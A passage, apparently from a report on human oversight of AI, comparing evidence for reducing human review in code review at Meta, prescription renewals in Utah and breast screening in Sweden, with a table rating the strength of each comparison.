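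The trial supports giving every case one expert and using the AI only to decide which cases get a second. In the health service's top class, giving a second reading only to the 52 answers that the judge flagged and the first expert approved would cut the total from 2,000 readings to 1,052, a reduction of 47%. The trial provides no evidence for dropping the first expert, because every woman in it had at least one.

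| Workflow | What a person always checks | Evidence for less review | Strength of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review at Meta | Excluded code and any change with a sign of risk | Clean 60-day records, and reverts and incidents during the rollout | Weak, because RADAR handles the safest changes |
| Prescription renewals in Utah (Doctronic) | Every renewal in the first two phases, and every escalated case | Agreement with the company's own physicians, not yet enough to leave the first phase after seven months | No comparison group |
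| Breast screening in Sweden | Every scan | A randomised trial with two years of follow-up | Strong for replacing two readers with one on most scans |
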